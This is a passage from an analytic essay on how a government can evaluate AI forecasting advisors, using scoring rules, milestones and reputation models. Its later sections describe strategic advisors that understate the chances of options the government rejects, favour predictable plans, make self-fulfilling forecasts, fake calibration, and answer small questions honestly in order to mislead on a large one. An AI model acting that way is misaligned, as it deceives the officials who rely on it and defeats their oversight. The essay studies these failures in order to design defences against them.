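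A strong link between an early event and a late one usually needs a common cause. Tereick distinguishes deep facts, which influence both events, from chance events, which influence only one. His example of a deep fact is a physical limit on improvements in computing, and his example of a chance event is office politics at a leading AI firm. The yield target is a fairly good milestone because the engineering skill that produces a good yield in 2029 should still matter in 2036. By contrast, an election-year waiver affects little besides the permits.

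Finding good milestones takes deliberate work. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters to generate questions about AI risk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, a small panel of superforecasters judged those resolving in 2030 to be, on average, nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting websites.

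### When support stops halfway

A milestone can support an advisor's diagnosis, and the diagnosis can support a plan, without the milestone supporting the plan. Supporters of a plan often argue as if this could not happen. Roche and Shogenji give an everyday counterexample in *Confirmation, Transitivity, and Moore*. Learning that someone is an academic philosopher makes it more likely that she has a doctorate, and a doctorate makes it more likely that someone is well paid, but being an academic philosopher does not make it more likely that she is well paid.

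The mineral question from the chip example can go wrong in the same way. Let the diagnosis be that the rival will use trade as a weapon, and let the claim about the plan be that domestic plants will turn out better than buying chips abroad. The leader gives the diagnosis 50%. She expects a restriction on minerals with a 50% chance if the diagnosis is right and 10% if it is wrong, which makes 30% overall, as the advisor said. Her chances that the plants turn out better are:

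| | Minerals restricted | No restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis right | 45% | 70% |
| Diagnosis wrong | 20% | 40% |

Before any news, the plan has about a 48% chance of success. If she learned only that the advisor's diagnosis of the rival was right, that chance would rise to 57.5%. A restriction on minerals raises the probability that the diagnosis is right from 50% to 83%. But the restriction also cuts off materials that the plants need, so the plan's chance of success falls to 41%.

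Roche and Shogenji favour a simple condition under which support carries through, which is that the evidence bears on the final claim only through the middle one. Someone who already knew whether the diagnosis was right would then learn nothing more about the plan from the milestone. Support still carries through if the milestone bears on the plan in other ways, as long as none of them counts against the plan. The restriction fails even this looser condition because it makes the plan worse in both rows of the table.

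An auditor's report that the plants have hit their yield target meets the condition, since the report affects the chip supply only through the yield. *A weaker condition for transitivity in probabilistic support* quotes an argument by Shogenji that this is generally true of testimony. The leader can therefore rely on honest auditors to pass the evidence along, and should instead question the inference from yield to strategy.

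A related mistake is to test a diagnosis and a strategy together, as if they were one claim. Philosophers call this the problem of irrelevant conjunction. Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004) point out that evidence can raise the probability of one claim without raising the probability that it and a second claim are both true. But they also note that if the first claim guarantees the evidence, the evidence raises the probability that both are true, even if the second claim is irrelevant.

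Suppose a diagnosis has a 50% chance of being correct, and the strategy has a 50% chance of being the right response if it is. The package of the two then has a 25% chance of being right. An event that the diagnosis guarantees, and that had a 70% chance overall, now happens. The probability of the diagnosis rises to 71% and that of the package to 36%, but the chance that the strategy is the right response to a correct diagnosis is still 50%. Even if further successes of the same kind made the diagnosis certain, the package would only reach 50%. Successful forecasts of this kind can therefore show that an advisor understands the rival very well without showing whether its strategy is right.

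### Small errors in a chain of steps

Long strategies usually need several steps to succeed in sequence. The chip plan might need permits, construction, machinery, yield and paying customers. If each step has a 90% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance that all five succeed is 0.9⁵, or 59%. At 80% each, it is 33%. An advisor that estimates 90% for each step when the true chance is 80% is therefore 10 percentage points too high on each step and 26 points too high on the whole plan. Over ten steps, it would estimate a 35% chance of success when the true chance is 11%.

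Scores are unlikely to expose an error of this size in time. Saying 90% for an event with an 80% chance worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.01. If each of five steps has an 80% chance, at least four will succeed 74% of the time, and that record would not look suspicious for an advisor that had said 90%. With the same error risks as in the earlier sample-size formula, it would take about 85 independent forecasts of 90% to show that the events were happening only 80% of the time, and the chip plan has only five.

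Each success also improves the plan's outlook because one fewer step remains. Once the permits arrive, someone who gives every step 80% should raise the plan's chance of success from 33% to 41%, and someone who gives every step 90% should raise it from 59% to 66%. Both are now more hopeful, but they have learned hardly anything about which of them is right. A government that treats its growing confidence in the plan as vindication of the advisor is confusing progress on the plan with evidence of the advisor's accuracy.

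The political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky made the problem of multiple steps famous in *Implementation*, a book about a federal programme in Oakland, California. According to Contemporary Thinkers' page on the book, they counted the points at which a programme needs somebody's clearance and calculated that its chance of success drops sharply as the number grows, even under near-ideal conditions. They found it remarkable that federal programmes are ever carried out.

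But many programmes do get carried out. Bowen (1982), in *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox*, argued that a fuller use of probability theory leads to much more optimism. Officials can persist after a refusal, package several clearances together, use early approvals to win later ones, or scale the policy down. Persistence alone makes a large difference. If officials can try each step twice, with an 80% chance each time, each step has a 96% chance of success and the chance of completing all five is 82%. Real second attempts take time and may have worse odds, so 82% is generous.

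Bowen also brings in conditional probabilities. Multiplying an advisor's figures for each step is correct only if each figure assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. If the advisor means that each step has a 90% chance considered alone, the chance of all five succeeding could be from 50% to 90%. It is 90% if the steps always succeed or fail together, and 50% if no two of them ever fail together. The leader should ask which kind of probability the advisor means, and whether it has already allowed for second attempts.

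### From a record to the advisor

The other inference starts from the advisor's several hundred forecasts on unrelated matters. Suppose many candidate advisors have answered the same short-range questions and one scores two standard deviations above the average, about as high as we would expect the best of thirty to score. How good should the leader expect that advisor to be at long-range questions?

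She needs two more numbers. The reliability of the record is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in skill, with luck accounting for the rest. The correlation between short-range and long-range skill measures how closely one goes with the other, from 0 for no connection to 1 for a perfect one. Take 0.5 for the reliability and 0.3 for the correlation. Both are assumptions for illustration and come from no measurement of AI advisors. The best estimate of the advisor's long-range skill is then

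2 × √0.5 × 0.3 = 0.42

standard deviations above the average. The square root allows for luck in the record and the correlation allows for the change of task. An advisor at this level would beat about 66% of its competitors, where the raw record suggested 98%. Because the estimate is so uncertain, there is still about a one-in-three chance that the advisor is below average on long-range questions.

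With other assumptions the expected advantage, in standard deviations, would be:

| Correlation of short-range and long-range skill | Reliability 0.5 | Reliability 0.8 | Reliability 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 1.07 | 1.20 |

Asking more short-range questions moves the leader to the right along a row. Going from a reliability of 0.5 to 0.8 takes about four times as many questions and raises the value in the middle row by only 0.12. No number of questions can take her past the last column. Learning that the correlation was 0.6 would help her more than a perfect short-range record, but she can learn the correlation only from long-range forecasts that have come due.

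The correlation between short-range and long-range skill also depends on which models are compared. Across all language models, old and new, it is probably fairly high, because weak models are bad at both. A government will choose among the strongest few, which differ much less. If the correlation is 0.6 across all models, it drops to about 0.35 in a group whose short-range skill varies half as much, under the usual statistical assumptions. A short-range record is therefore better for ruling out weak advisors than for choosing among strong ones.

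### Why short-range skill may not carry over

An advisor can do well on most short-range questions by using base rates and current news and assuming that things will stay much as they are. Suppose that each year there is a 3% chance of a structural break, such as a new technology that makes the plants obsolete. Over three months the chance is under 1%, and ignoring it worsens an advisor's Brier score by about 0.00006 on average. Over ten years the chance is 26%, and ignoring it worsens the score by about 0.07. A short-range record therefore can't distinguish an advisor that accounts for such breaks from one that ignores them.

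Other actors have little time to react within three months. Over ten years, the rival can subsidise its own plants, allies can build too many, and foreign firms can cut prices until the new plants lose money. Each reaction provokes others, so a long-range advisor has to predict correctly how they build up, which questions about next month barely test.

Advisors also receive short-range questions already written, which obscures a distinction Tereick draws between two kinds of expertise. A specialist can tell apart more possible futures, and so can ask about a technical development that an outsider would never think of. A good forecaster assigns accurate probabilities to possibilities that somebody has already listed. An advisor's score mainly measures the forecaster's skill, but a ten-year strategy can fail because of a development that nobody listed.

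Some of the advice rests on value judgments that no event will settle, such as whether secure chips in 2036 are worth higher taxes today. An advisor could forecast every consequence correctly and still recommend a trade-off that the country's citizens would reject.

Skill is uneven even among short-range questions. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) tested several families of language models on real events from after their training data ended. Performance varied with the kind of question, and supplying recent news improved accuracy in some domains and reduced it in others. The models sometimes gave too much weight to rumours or recent events, or drifted away from the question's definitions. A government that averages all domains into one score may therefore trust its advisor's views on trade policy because of the advisor's skill at forecasting something quite different. *Pitfalls in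 Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives two broad reasons for caution about claims that such models match people, one of which is the difficulty of extrapolating from test results to real-world forecasting.

Short-range and long-range accuracy may still be correlated. Starting from a base rate, keeping track of uncertainty and changing one's mind in proportion to the evidence should help at any horizon. When the same underlying facts drive both early and late events, knowing those facts will improve both kinds of forecast. If an advisor does badly on short-range questions, the leader also has good reason to doubt its long-range forecasts, since it seems to lack skills that both require. We can't tell from theory alone whether the correlation is nearer 0.1 or 0.6.

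### Plans that can be revised

A government may not need good ten-year forecasts if it can change course. It can adjust its policy as it learns more, and in 2035 it can use a one-year forecast for 2036. Millner and Heyen (2018), in *Prediction*, built an economic model to find out how much accurate short-range forecasts can make up for poor long-range ones.

In each period the decision-maker sets the level of a policy, such as a tax. The best level changes over time, and she loses half the squared distance between her choice and the best level for that period. Changing the policy also costs money, in proportion to the square of the change. A jump of two units therefore costs twice as much as two separate moves of one unit, which gives her a reason to look ahead and start early. Every period she receives new forecasts for all future periods, and the accuracy of each forecast depends on how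 far away its period is.

Her best choice is a weighted average of the current policy and the levels she expects to be best in the present and each future period. The weights on those levels shrink by a constant factor with each period further ahead. With an adjustment cost that Millner and Heyen consider fairly large and a discount of about 5% per period, the current policy gets about 58% of the weight, the present period 19% and the next period 11%. The period ten steps ahead gets less than 0.1%.

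Millner and Heyen's model favours short-range accuracy once it accounts for the forecasts still to come. They gave the decision-maker a hypothetical fixed amount of accuracy to divide among all horizons, and she put most of it into forecasts one to four steps ahead. Even with very large adjustment costs, she put very little beyond ten steps. If later forecasts are ignored, a small gain in accuracy can be worth more at a long horizon than at a short one, because distant periods are the most uncertain and early warning lowers adjustment costs.

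A step in the model is the interval between forecast updates, so converting the result into years depends on the length of that interval. If the chip programme gets new forecasts every six months, four steps are two years. With yearly updates, four steps are four years, and ten steps cover the entire plan.

For the leader, this is the best argument for valuing a short-range record in its own right. Suppose, with invented figures, that the full subsidy costs 10 billion and secure supply would be worth 20 billion. At a 51% chance of success, paying everything in 2027 has an expected gain of 0.2 billion. Suppose instead that she can pay 3 billion first and the other 7 billion only if the plants hit their yield target, which has a 60% chance and would raise the chance of success to 65%. The expected gain triples to 0.6 billion, because she can stop if the plants miss the target, when paying the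 other 7 billion would give only a 30% chance of success.

Even with instalments, the leader needs some long-range judgment, because the decision still relies on the 65%, which no event before 2036 will test. This problem doesn't arise in the model, where the decision-maker gains or loses in each period according to how well the policy suits that period. But most of the chip plan's benefit comes at the end, so the government could spend years adjusting skilfully towards a goal that was wrong from the start.

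Millner and Heyen also assume that the decision-maker does not influence the conditions she is adapting to. They consider this fair for a firm, or for a small country adapting to a changing climate, but less so for large actors whose decisions change those conditions. A state that subsidises chips, for example, may provoke the restrictions it fears. They also assume that losses are symmetric, so that having too little of something is exactly as bad as having too much. For a country under blockade, a shortage of chips would probably be worse than a surplus.

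The argument fails outright when a choice is irreversible. The American Economic Association's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), a summary of the work that includes an interview with Millner, gives the example of farmers, who can't change their crops a couple of months into the season and so need a forecast for the whole season before they plant. If parliament has to commit all 10 billion in 2027, the yield result in 2029 comes too late to save any of the money. The decision then depends entirely on the original 51%. If the true figure is 46%, the expected gain of 0.2 billion becomes an expected loss of 0.8 billion.

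A warning can also come too late to act on, even if the plan can in theory be revised. If new plants take four years to build and an advisor can foresee a blockade only two years ahead, its warning will be correct but too late for the decision to build, though it might still help with stockpiling. Karger and colleagues ask how early and how accurate a forecast must be to inform a decision in time. For each major choice, the leader can compare the time the government needs to respond with the longest horizon at which the advisor has a record. If the response takes longer, she must again rely on the uncertain correlation between short-range and long-range skill.

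## What scoring rewards when the advisor has its own aims

The calculations so far assume that the advisor reports what it believes. A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best policy only under certain conditions. One condition, which McCarthy stated in 1956, is that neither the forecaster nor the person who asks for the forecast can influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) quotes this assumption, then drops it. The assumption fails for an advisor to a government once the government acts on its advice, because the advice can then influence the event.

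In the theory of incentives, a strategic advisor is one that chooses its statements for their effect on its score, its reputation or the decision. It need not be malicious. A consultant who words her report to keep her contract is a strategic advisor, and an AI system can behave like one because its developer kept the version that scored best.

### Steering the choice

Suppose the government can secure its chip supply in two ways. Option A has a 60% chance of success and option B has a 10% chance, and the advisor knows this. The government will take whichever option gets the higher forecast. It can score only that forecast, because nobody will find out how the other option would have gone. An honest forecast has an expected Brier score of p(1−p), which is 0.24 for A and 0.09 for B.

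If the advisor is honest, the government chooses A and the advisor's expected penalty is 0.24. If it claims that A has only a 5% chance of success and stays honest about B, the government chooses B, which fails nine times in ten, and the advisor's expected penalty drops to 0.09. The lie about A doesn't add to the penalty, because the government never tries A and so that forecast is never scored.

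The advisor would not benefit from overstating B's chances. To make B look better than an honest 60% for A, it would have to give B more than 60%, and its expected score on B would then be above 0.34. The danger is therefore that the advisor will be too pessimistic about the option the government rejects.

Othman and Sandholm described the problem in 2010. According to Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), they proved that no symmetric scoring rule can solve it for a single advisor if the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best. A symmetric rule treats success and failure alike, as the Brier and logarithmic scores do. In their example, the better option has a 50% chance of success and the worse one 25%. If the advisor claims 20% for the better option, the decision-maker takes the worse one, and the advisor's expected logarithmic score improves from 0.69 to 0.56 (lower is better).

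Markets have the same weakness. In 1999 Hanson proposed decision markets, in which traders forecast the result of each option, the decision-maker takes the most promising one, and bets on the others are void. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market forecast is a two-thirds chance of profit for solar and a two-fifths chance for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar has only a one-third chance. Traders earn money by improving on the previous forecast. If she is honest, the company picks wind and she earns nothing, because she hasn't changed the wind forecast. If she claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar and pays her for correcting the solar forecast, even though she believes wind is the better investment.

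Scoring interim forecasts also gives an advisor a reason to recommend plans with predictable milestones. The three chip-plant milestones, at 80%, 30% and 60%, have an expected average Brier score of 0.20 even if those probabilities are correct. A stockpiling plan with three milestones at 95% would have an expected score of 0.05, and lower is better. If a government judges its advisor by the milestone forecasts for the plans it adopts, the advisor has a reason to recommend stockpiling whether or not that is better for the country.

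### Choosing at random

Chen and colleagues prove that an advisor can't improve its expected score by steering the choice if the government gives every option some chance of being chosen and divides the score on the option it takes by that option's chance. Suppose the government takes the option with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time. It then divides the score by 0.95 in the first case and by 0.05 in the second, which multiplies the second score by 20. An honest advisor expects a score of 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33, whichever option the government is more likely to take. An advisor that claims 5% for A expects a worse score, 0.63, because the government still takes A 5% of the time, and the score for the false forecast is then multiplied by 20.

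Chen and colleagues compare the decision-maker to a teaching assistant with time to mark only one question on each exam paper. Students will neglect any question they expect her to skip. They will prepare equally for every question if she might mark any of them and gives more weight to the ones she marks rarely.

The government can make the chance of taking the worse option as small as it likes, but that chance cannot be zero for a decision market, and it can be zero for a single advisor only in exceptional cases. Taking B one time in twenty lowers the chance of success from 60% to 57.5%. If a secure supply is worth 20 billion, the average loss is 0.5 billion, and in the bad case a minister has to tell parliament that a lottery picked a plan with a 10% chance of success. Lowering the chance of taking B to one in a thousand makes the average loss trivial, but then the score deters the advisor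 only through an event that will probably never occur in the life of any government, and the advisor has to believe that it could. Hudson doubts that people can commit to taking a sufficiently bad option at random, and adds that they may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose. The method suits small, recurring decisions, such as which of two training schemes to try in each of fifty towns, much better than a single ten-year strategy.

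### Paying for results and setting advisors against each other

A government could instead ask for a recommendation, follow it, and reward the advisor according to the outcome. Oesterheld and Conitzer show in *Decision Scoring Rules* that the rewards that make an honest recommendation best for the advisor are those that rise linearly with the value the government obtains. This amounts to giving or selling the advisor shares in the project.

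In the chip case, a share might pay 1 if the supply is secure in 2036 and nothing otherwise, and the government could offer shares at every price from 0 to 1. An advisor that thinks option A has a 60% chance of securing the supply would buy every share priced below 0.60, which would reveal its estimate. If it gives option B only a 10% chance, it would expect to make far less from shares in B, so it has an incentive to recommend A.

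Such a scheme can reward honesty only about which action is best and how valuable it is on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that any extra reward for accuracy about the action's other results would distort the recommendation. In their extreme example, the best action has many equally likely outcomes, while another action is certain to turn out badly. An advisor scored with a Brier-type rule recommends the bad action because its outcome is easier to predict. Scoring forecasts of facts that the government will learn before it acts doesn't distort the recommendation. By the same reasoning, the government can safely score its advisor on next month's interest rate, which the chip decision won't affect, but scoring the milestones of the recommended plan encourages the advisor to recommend predictable plans.

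Because shares don't pay out until 2036, they give the advisor a good motive in 2027 but give the leader no evidence about it until the strategy is over. Hudson points out that the government would also have to put numbers on everything it values, and that the outcome might change what the government values or its ability to report honestly. Oesterheld and Conitzer warn against letting any advisor bet on failure when several hold shares, because that advisor would profit from a bad plan.

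Some advisors have a stake in the decision, for example because the company that built the advisor also supplies chip-makers. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) designs scoring rules for this case. Chen and colleagues describe one solution, due to Boutilier, as compensating the expert for whatever it loses when the decision-maker picks an action the expert likes less. The expert then has no reason to mislead. But the decision-maker has to know the size of the stake to set the payment, and Boutilier assumes that the decision does not affect the event the expert is forecasting.

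Hudson proposes using at least two advisors and scoring each by the difference between its result and its rivals'. If both advisors steer the government to option B and forecast B honestly, they tie, so neither gains from B being easier to forecast. If instead one claims 5% for A while the other says 60%, and the government believes the more hopeful forecast for each option, the government chooses A and the first advisor ends up 0.30 behind on average. Hudson proves that under these rules the government always gets its preferred option when every advisor plays its best response to the others. In Hudson's experiments with a simple simulated environment, models trained to compete did not learn to steer. When models had already learned to steer, competition eliminated the behavior faster than removing the reward for it did.

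The basic proof assumes that every advisor knows the true probabilities. It also requires the government to ignore the gloomier forecast for each option, which is a demanding requirement when advisors disagree about a war. With two advisors, averaging the forecasts also works if the government maximises expected value. Two copies of the same language model may not be effective rivals, because they may distort the same forecast in the same way, and then neither gains from exposing the other.

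*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) treats four methods as interchangeable parts of one solution: random choice, compensation, competition, and proxy outcomes that do not depend on the decision. Each is meant to score the advice against something the advice did not select. Proxies are probably the most practical for a state. For instance, the future world price of chips may bear on both options, and the government will observe it whichever one it chooses.

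### Forecasts that change what they predict

An advisor can also affect its score without affecting which option is chosen, because publishing a forecast may change the event it predicts. Researchers call such forecasts performative. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) count a forecast as honest if it is still correct after people have reacted to it. They call such a forecast a fixed point.

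Their example is a newspaper whose AI system forecasts a run on a bank. Readers who see a high figure withdraw their money, and the formula that they use for this reaction has three fixed points, at 10%, 60% and 90%. Applying the Brier score to their formula gives these results:

| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance after the announcement | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
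| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The system that announces that a bank run is certain gets the best score. Its forecast is slightly wrong, but announcing it makes the outcome so much more predictable that the gain in score outweighs the small error. The bank and its customers would have been far better off with the 10% forecast, which was just as honest as the 90% one.

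Bank runs are an extreme case, but scoring can also distort forecasts that only weakly influence the outcome. Suppose the rival state reads the advisor's forecast of a mineral restriction, and every ten points in the forecast raise the true chance by two points. A forecast of 30% would then match the true chance. But the advisor gets its best expected Brier score by publishing about 23%, which makes the true chance just under 29%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast almost never matches the chance that results from publishing it, whichever strictly proper score the government uses. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common.

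They also find a partial remedy for yes-or-no questions. If the forecast's influence has a known limit, they can design scores that bring the best report as close as they like to an honest one. This is impossible with more than two outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) adds audits, such as a subpoena for the documents behind a bank's figures, and describes a simple class of scores that discourages manipulation when combined with them. A cruder method is to seal the forecast until the question resolves, which removes its influence but also prevents anyone from acting on it.

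Sometimes no forecast can be right. Boeken and colleagues imagine that officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid cases is above one half, and that distancing always works. A high forecast then prevents the cases, while a low one lets them spread. A conditional forecast avoids this problem by predicting many cases without distancing and few with it. Both predictions can be correct, provided that the forecast affects cases only through the officials' decision. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change similarly projects temperatures for several scenarios of air pollution.

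But the officials take only one of the two actions, so an advisor giving conditional forecasts can again steer them with a false forecast for the action they don't take. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scores generally don't prevent this, even when conditioning has made a correct forecast possible.

They also mention another approach, from researchers who forecast Covid cases over horizons so short that new health measures would hardly have had time to work. This is convenient for scoring, but it is also why a short-range record may make an advisor look better than it is. A forecast for next week mostly describes what is already under way, while a forecast for 2036 that shapes the government's policy has nine years to change its own result.

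### Passing a test without knowledge

An advisor may also know nothing and want to look competent, and a calibration test may not expose it. Dawid proved in 1982 that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities will pass such a test in the long run, but Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing can pass it too.

Pomatto's *Calibration and Approachability* states the theorem that, for any level of precision, some randomised forecasting method almost surely becomes calibrated to that precision, whatever sequence of events occurs. The method uses only its own past forecasts and their results.

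The simplest version allows two forecasts, a 25% or a 75% chance of rain. The forecaster passes if it rains on at most half of the 25% days and at least half of the 75% days. She tracks a shortfall, which is the number of dry days minus rainy days among her 75% forecasts, and an excess, which is the number of rainy days minus dry days among her 25% forecasts. If there is no shortfall, she says 75%, and if there is no excess, she says 25%. If both are positive, she picks at random, saying 25% with probability shortfall / (shortfall + excess).

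Suppose the shortfall is 2 and the excess is 4, and the forecaster says 25% with probability one third and 75% with probability two thirds. If it rains, there is a one-third chance that the excess grows to 5 and a two-thirds chance that the shortfall shrinks to 1. If it stays dry, there is a one-third chance that the excess shrinks to 3 and a two-thirds chance that the shortfall grows to 3. In both cases the sum of the two squares, now 20, rises by exactly 1 on average. It rises no faster than this whatever the weather, so even if she has no skill at predicting rain, after 400 days the sum is at most about 400 and neither total is typically above 20, which is 5% of the record.

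So the trick works on a finite record, but only if there are many results and the forecaster learns each one before making the next forecast. It does not work if a government collects 400 answers on the same day, or for a ten-year forecast, which gives the forecaster no feedback to use. The forecasts are also poor. Where rain is a coin toss, the method passes its own rather coarse test with a Brier score of 0.31, which is worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every day.

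Sandroni showed in 2003 that a whole class of tests has the same defect as calibration. The class includes any test that reaches a verdict in finite time and that a true expert would pass with a probability of, say, 95%, whatever the true probabilities are. Someone who knows nothing has a randomised strategy that passes such a test with a probability as close to 95% as she likes, whatever the outcomes. Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result in 2008 and 2009.

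The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. If the forecaster knew the probabilities nature was using to choose events, she could report them and pass, since the test accepts true experts. A minimax theorem, a standard tool of game theory, then shows that there is a single random mixture of reports that does nearly as well against every choice nature could make. The theorem does not by itself provide a practical way to compute this mixture, and some researchers have looked for tests that uninformed forecasters with limited computing power cannot pass.

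*Testable Forecasts* (Pomatto, 2019) gives another example, which shows how little data a trick may need. A forecaster is compared with a benchmark, such as 50% for every event, and passes if she gave the actual results a higher joint probability than the benchmark did. The three chip-plant milestones can turn out in eight ways. She picks one of the eight at random, declares it impossible and slightly raises the probability of the other seven. She fails only if the one she ruled out occurs, so her chance of passing is 87.5%. With ten milestones, it is 99.9%.

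Her margin of victory is tiny, and the government could demand a large one. Suppose it requires the forecaster to have given the results at least ten times the probability the benchmark gave them. If the benchmark is correct, no strategy has more than a one in ten chance of passing. But a true expert would then report the benchmark's probabilities and fail too. With the three milestones and a benchmark of 50% for each, even a forecaster with perfect foresight would fail, because the benchmark gives the results a probability of one in eight, and certainty is only eight times that. The demand makes sense only for a long record, and only if the government is willing to assume that a real expert would forecast much better than the benchmark.

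### How a tester can avoid the problem

That assumption restricts the theories a forecaster may propose, which is the most useful way around Sandroni's result. The result requires the test to accept an expert whatever the truth is, but statisticians rarely try to allow for every possible truth. Pomatto lets the tester fix a set of possible theories in advance and reject any forecast that doesn't come from the set. He proves that a test can separate experts from pretenders when some way of averaging over the theories gives forecasts very different from those of any single theory.

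Suppose many plants all have the same chance of succeeding, and the only possible theories put that chance at 20% or 80%. An observer who considers both theories equally likely gives the first plant 50% and, after several successes, gives the next one nearly 80%. Under either theory the forecast would stay the same after each success, so a pretender can't pass by averaging the two and has to commit to one. She has an even chance of guessing right with two theories, and a lower chance with a larger set of clearly different theories. Pomatto also shows that, for a given amount of data and a given risk of rejecting experts, the hardest test to game is a comparison of likelihoods, like the ones the leader used to weigh the advisor's theory of chip-making against its rival. The leader's difficulty is that nobody can list the possible theories of the next ten years of world politics.

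The tester could also require the advisor to give forecasts for every contingency in advance. Three milestones in a fixed order require seven probabilities: one for the first, two for the second and four for the third. Ten milestones require 1,023. The full table prevents the advisor from inventing its reaction to a failure afterwards, but it is not enough by itself, because Sandroni's result holds even when the tester sees the whole table.

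Dekel and Feinberg (2006) and Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) found tests that use the full table and resist manipulation but may never reach a verdict. Pomatto explains the idea with swans. The forecaster submits a complete theory, and the tester works out a number n so large that, according to the theory, a run of n white swans followed at some point by a black one is very unlikely. The tester rejects the theory if that happens. A pretender who picks at random from a finite list of theories is certain to fail if the white run is longer than the largest n for any theory on her list and a black swan then appears. But as long as every swan is white, the tester can never declare that the theory has passed, so a government that has to approve a budget in March can't use such a test.

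Comparing several experts is more promising. Feinberg and Stewart (2008) proposed cross-calibration, which checks each forecaster's calibration separately for each combination of forecasts. Suppose one advisor gives 50% to each of 200 events and half of them happen, so it is perfectly calibrated. A second advisor gives 90% to half of the events and 10% to the rest, and the events happen at those rates. The first advisor fails cross-calibration because it gave 50% to the events that the second gave 90%, and 90% of those happened. The check exposes an advisor's ignorance only if another advisor in the comparison knows more. A method that Al-Najjar and Weinstein published the same year, which compares the likelihoods of two forecasters' predictions, also assumes that at least one of them is informed. A government whose advisors all run on the same underlying model would therefore learn little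 from either method.

These theorems are therefore less of a problem for an ordinary scored record than they seem. A government that uses the Brier score, compares it with a sensible baseline and sets its own questions is prepared to reject an expert who can't beat the baseline, so it has already dropped the requirement that makes the tricks possible. The theorems most weaken a developer's claim that its advisor's good calibration proves knowledge.

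### Spending a reputation

A test of skill doesn't show what an advisor wants. Sobel modelled this problem in 1985 with an advisor that may be a friend or an enemy of the person it advises. The friend always tells the truth. The enemy has opposed interests and can do harm only if that person believes it. Morris (2001) writes in *Political Correctness* that Sobel, and later Bénabou and Laroque, showed that the enemy sometimes tells the truth to build its reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it.

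Whether an enemy advisor lies on small questions depends on the stakes. Suppose it gains 1 by misleading the leader on a small question and 100 by misleading her on the chip strategy, and she stops listening after the first lie she discovers. If she caught it lying on a small question, it would lose the chance to gain 100, so it answers every small question truthfully until it can mislead her on the chip strategy.

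If friend and enemy both answer small questions truthfully, a run of honest answers is equally probable from each, so a leader who starts out 90% sure that her advisor is a friend is still 90% sure after 300 honest answers. The record would be informative only if an enemy sometimes told a detectable lie. If it did so on 1% of small questions, it would get through 300 of them without one only about 5% of the time, and a clean record would raise her confidence to over 99%. The value of a clean record as evidence of motive therefore depends on how patient she thinks an enemy would be, which she can't learn from the record.

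In practice, lies about probabilities are hard to detect. An advisor that gives a 10% chance to an event that then happens may have lied or been unlucky. Bénabou and Laroque studied this version, in which even a truthful advisor has imperfect information. A wrong statement need not expose an enemy, so the enemy has some room to lie on middling questions as well.

Long horizons make this problem worse. In these models, the decision-maker learns the truth after each round, so the enemy stays honest while larger gains are still to come, for fear of losing its influence. A false forecast about 2036 carries no such risk until 2036. The enemy can therefore pursue its aim by misleading the leader on the strategy, and still keep its reputation for nine years by answering short-range questions correctly.

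Paying for the plants in instalments limits the damage, because the leader risks less on each piece of advice. An enemy that expects further and larger decisions has a reason to be honest about the present one. In models like Sobel's, the danger is greatest when one decision is much larger than everything that follows it, or when the relationship is about to end.

### Honest advisors who distort

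Morris asked what a well-meaning advisor does when the decision-maker suspects it of bias. In his model, the advisor gets imperfect information about which of two situations holds. A well-meaning advisor shares the decision-maker's aims, while a biased one wants more of some policy, say the chip subsidy, whatever the facts. After the decision, everyone sees what the situation was, the decision-maker revises her opinion of the advisor, and they face a second decision of the same kind.

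Suppose the advisor's information is right 80% of the time and the leader starts out 50% confident that the advisor is unbiased. If unbiased advisors report what they see and biased ones always recommend the subsidy, then a recommendation against it proves that the advisor is unbiased. A recommendation for the subsidy lowers the leader's confidence to 44% even if it turns out to be right, because a biased advisor was more likely to make it. If it turns out to be wrong, her confidence falls to 17%.

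A good advisor that wants the leader to listen next time therefore has a reason to recommend against the subsidy even when its information favours the subsidy. Morris mentions a Cold War analyst who thought better relations with Cuba were wise but did not want to seem soft on communism. When the second decision matters enough to the good advisor, the leader learns nothing from the first recommendation, because she knows about this incentive and ignores the advice.

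Concern for reputation can distort the advice of unbiased advisors, but it also restrains biased ones and helps the decision-maker tell the two kinds apart. Any of these three effects can outweigh the others, so Morris does not conclude that governments should stop judging advisors by their past. Morris also cites Scharfstein and Stein (1990) on managers who say what people expect because they want to look clever. A government that dismisses advisors for surprising forecasts should expect fewer surprising forecasts, including correct ones.

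### Which assumptions fit AI advisors

A language model learns mostly from existing text, which its predictions can't change. As Oesterheld and colleagues note, this training in effect uses a logarithmic score, so it rewards accurate prediction of the text without rewarding steering. Hudson lists several ways in which such a system could still steer people. It might choose among possible answers by their expected score, because its developers built it to do so or because it learned to. Developers and customers might keep the systems with the best records, which would favour steering even if no one had trained for it. Or a system that learned to aim for accuracy on historical data might keep that aim in a setting where it can influence the result.

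The second of these assumes the least about the advisor. A government that tries thirty advisors and keeps the one with the best milestone record will tend to select one that favours predictable plans, even if none of the thirty has anything we could properly call an aim.

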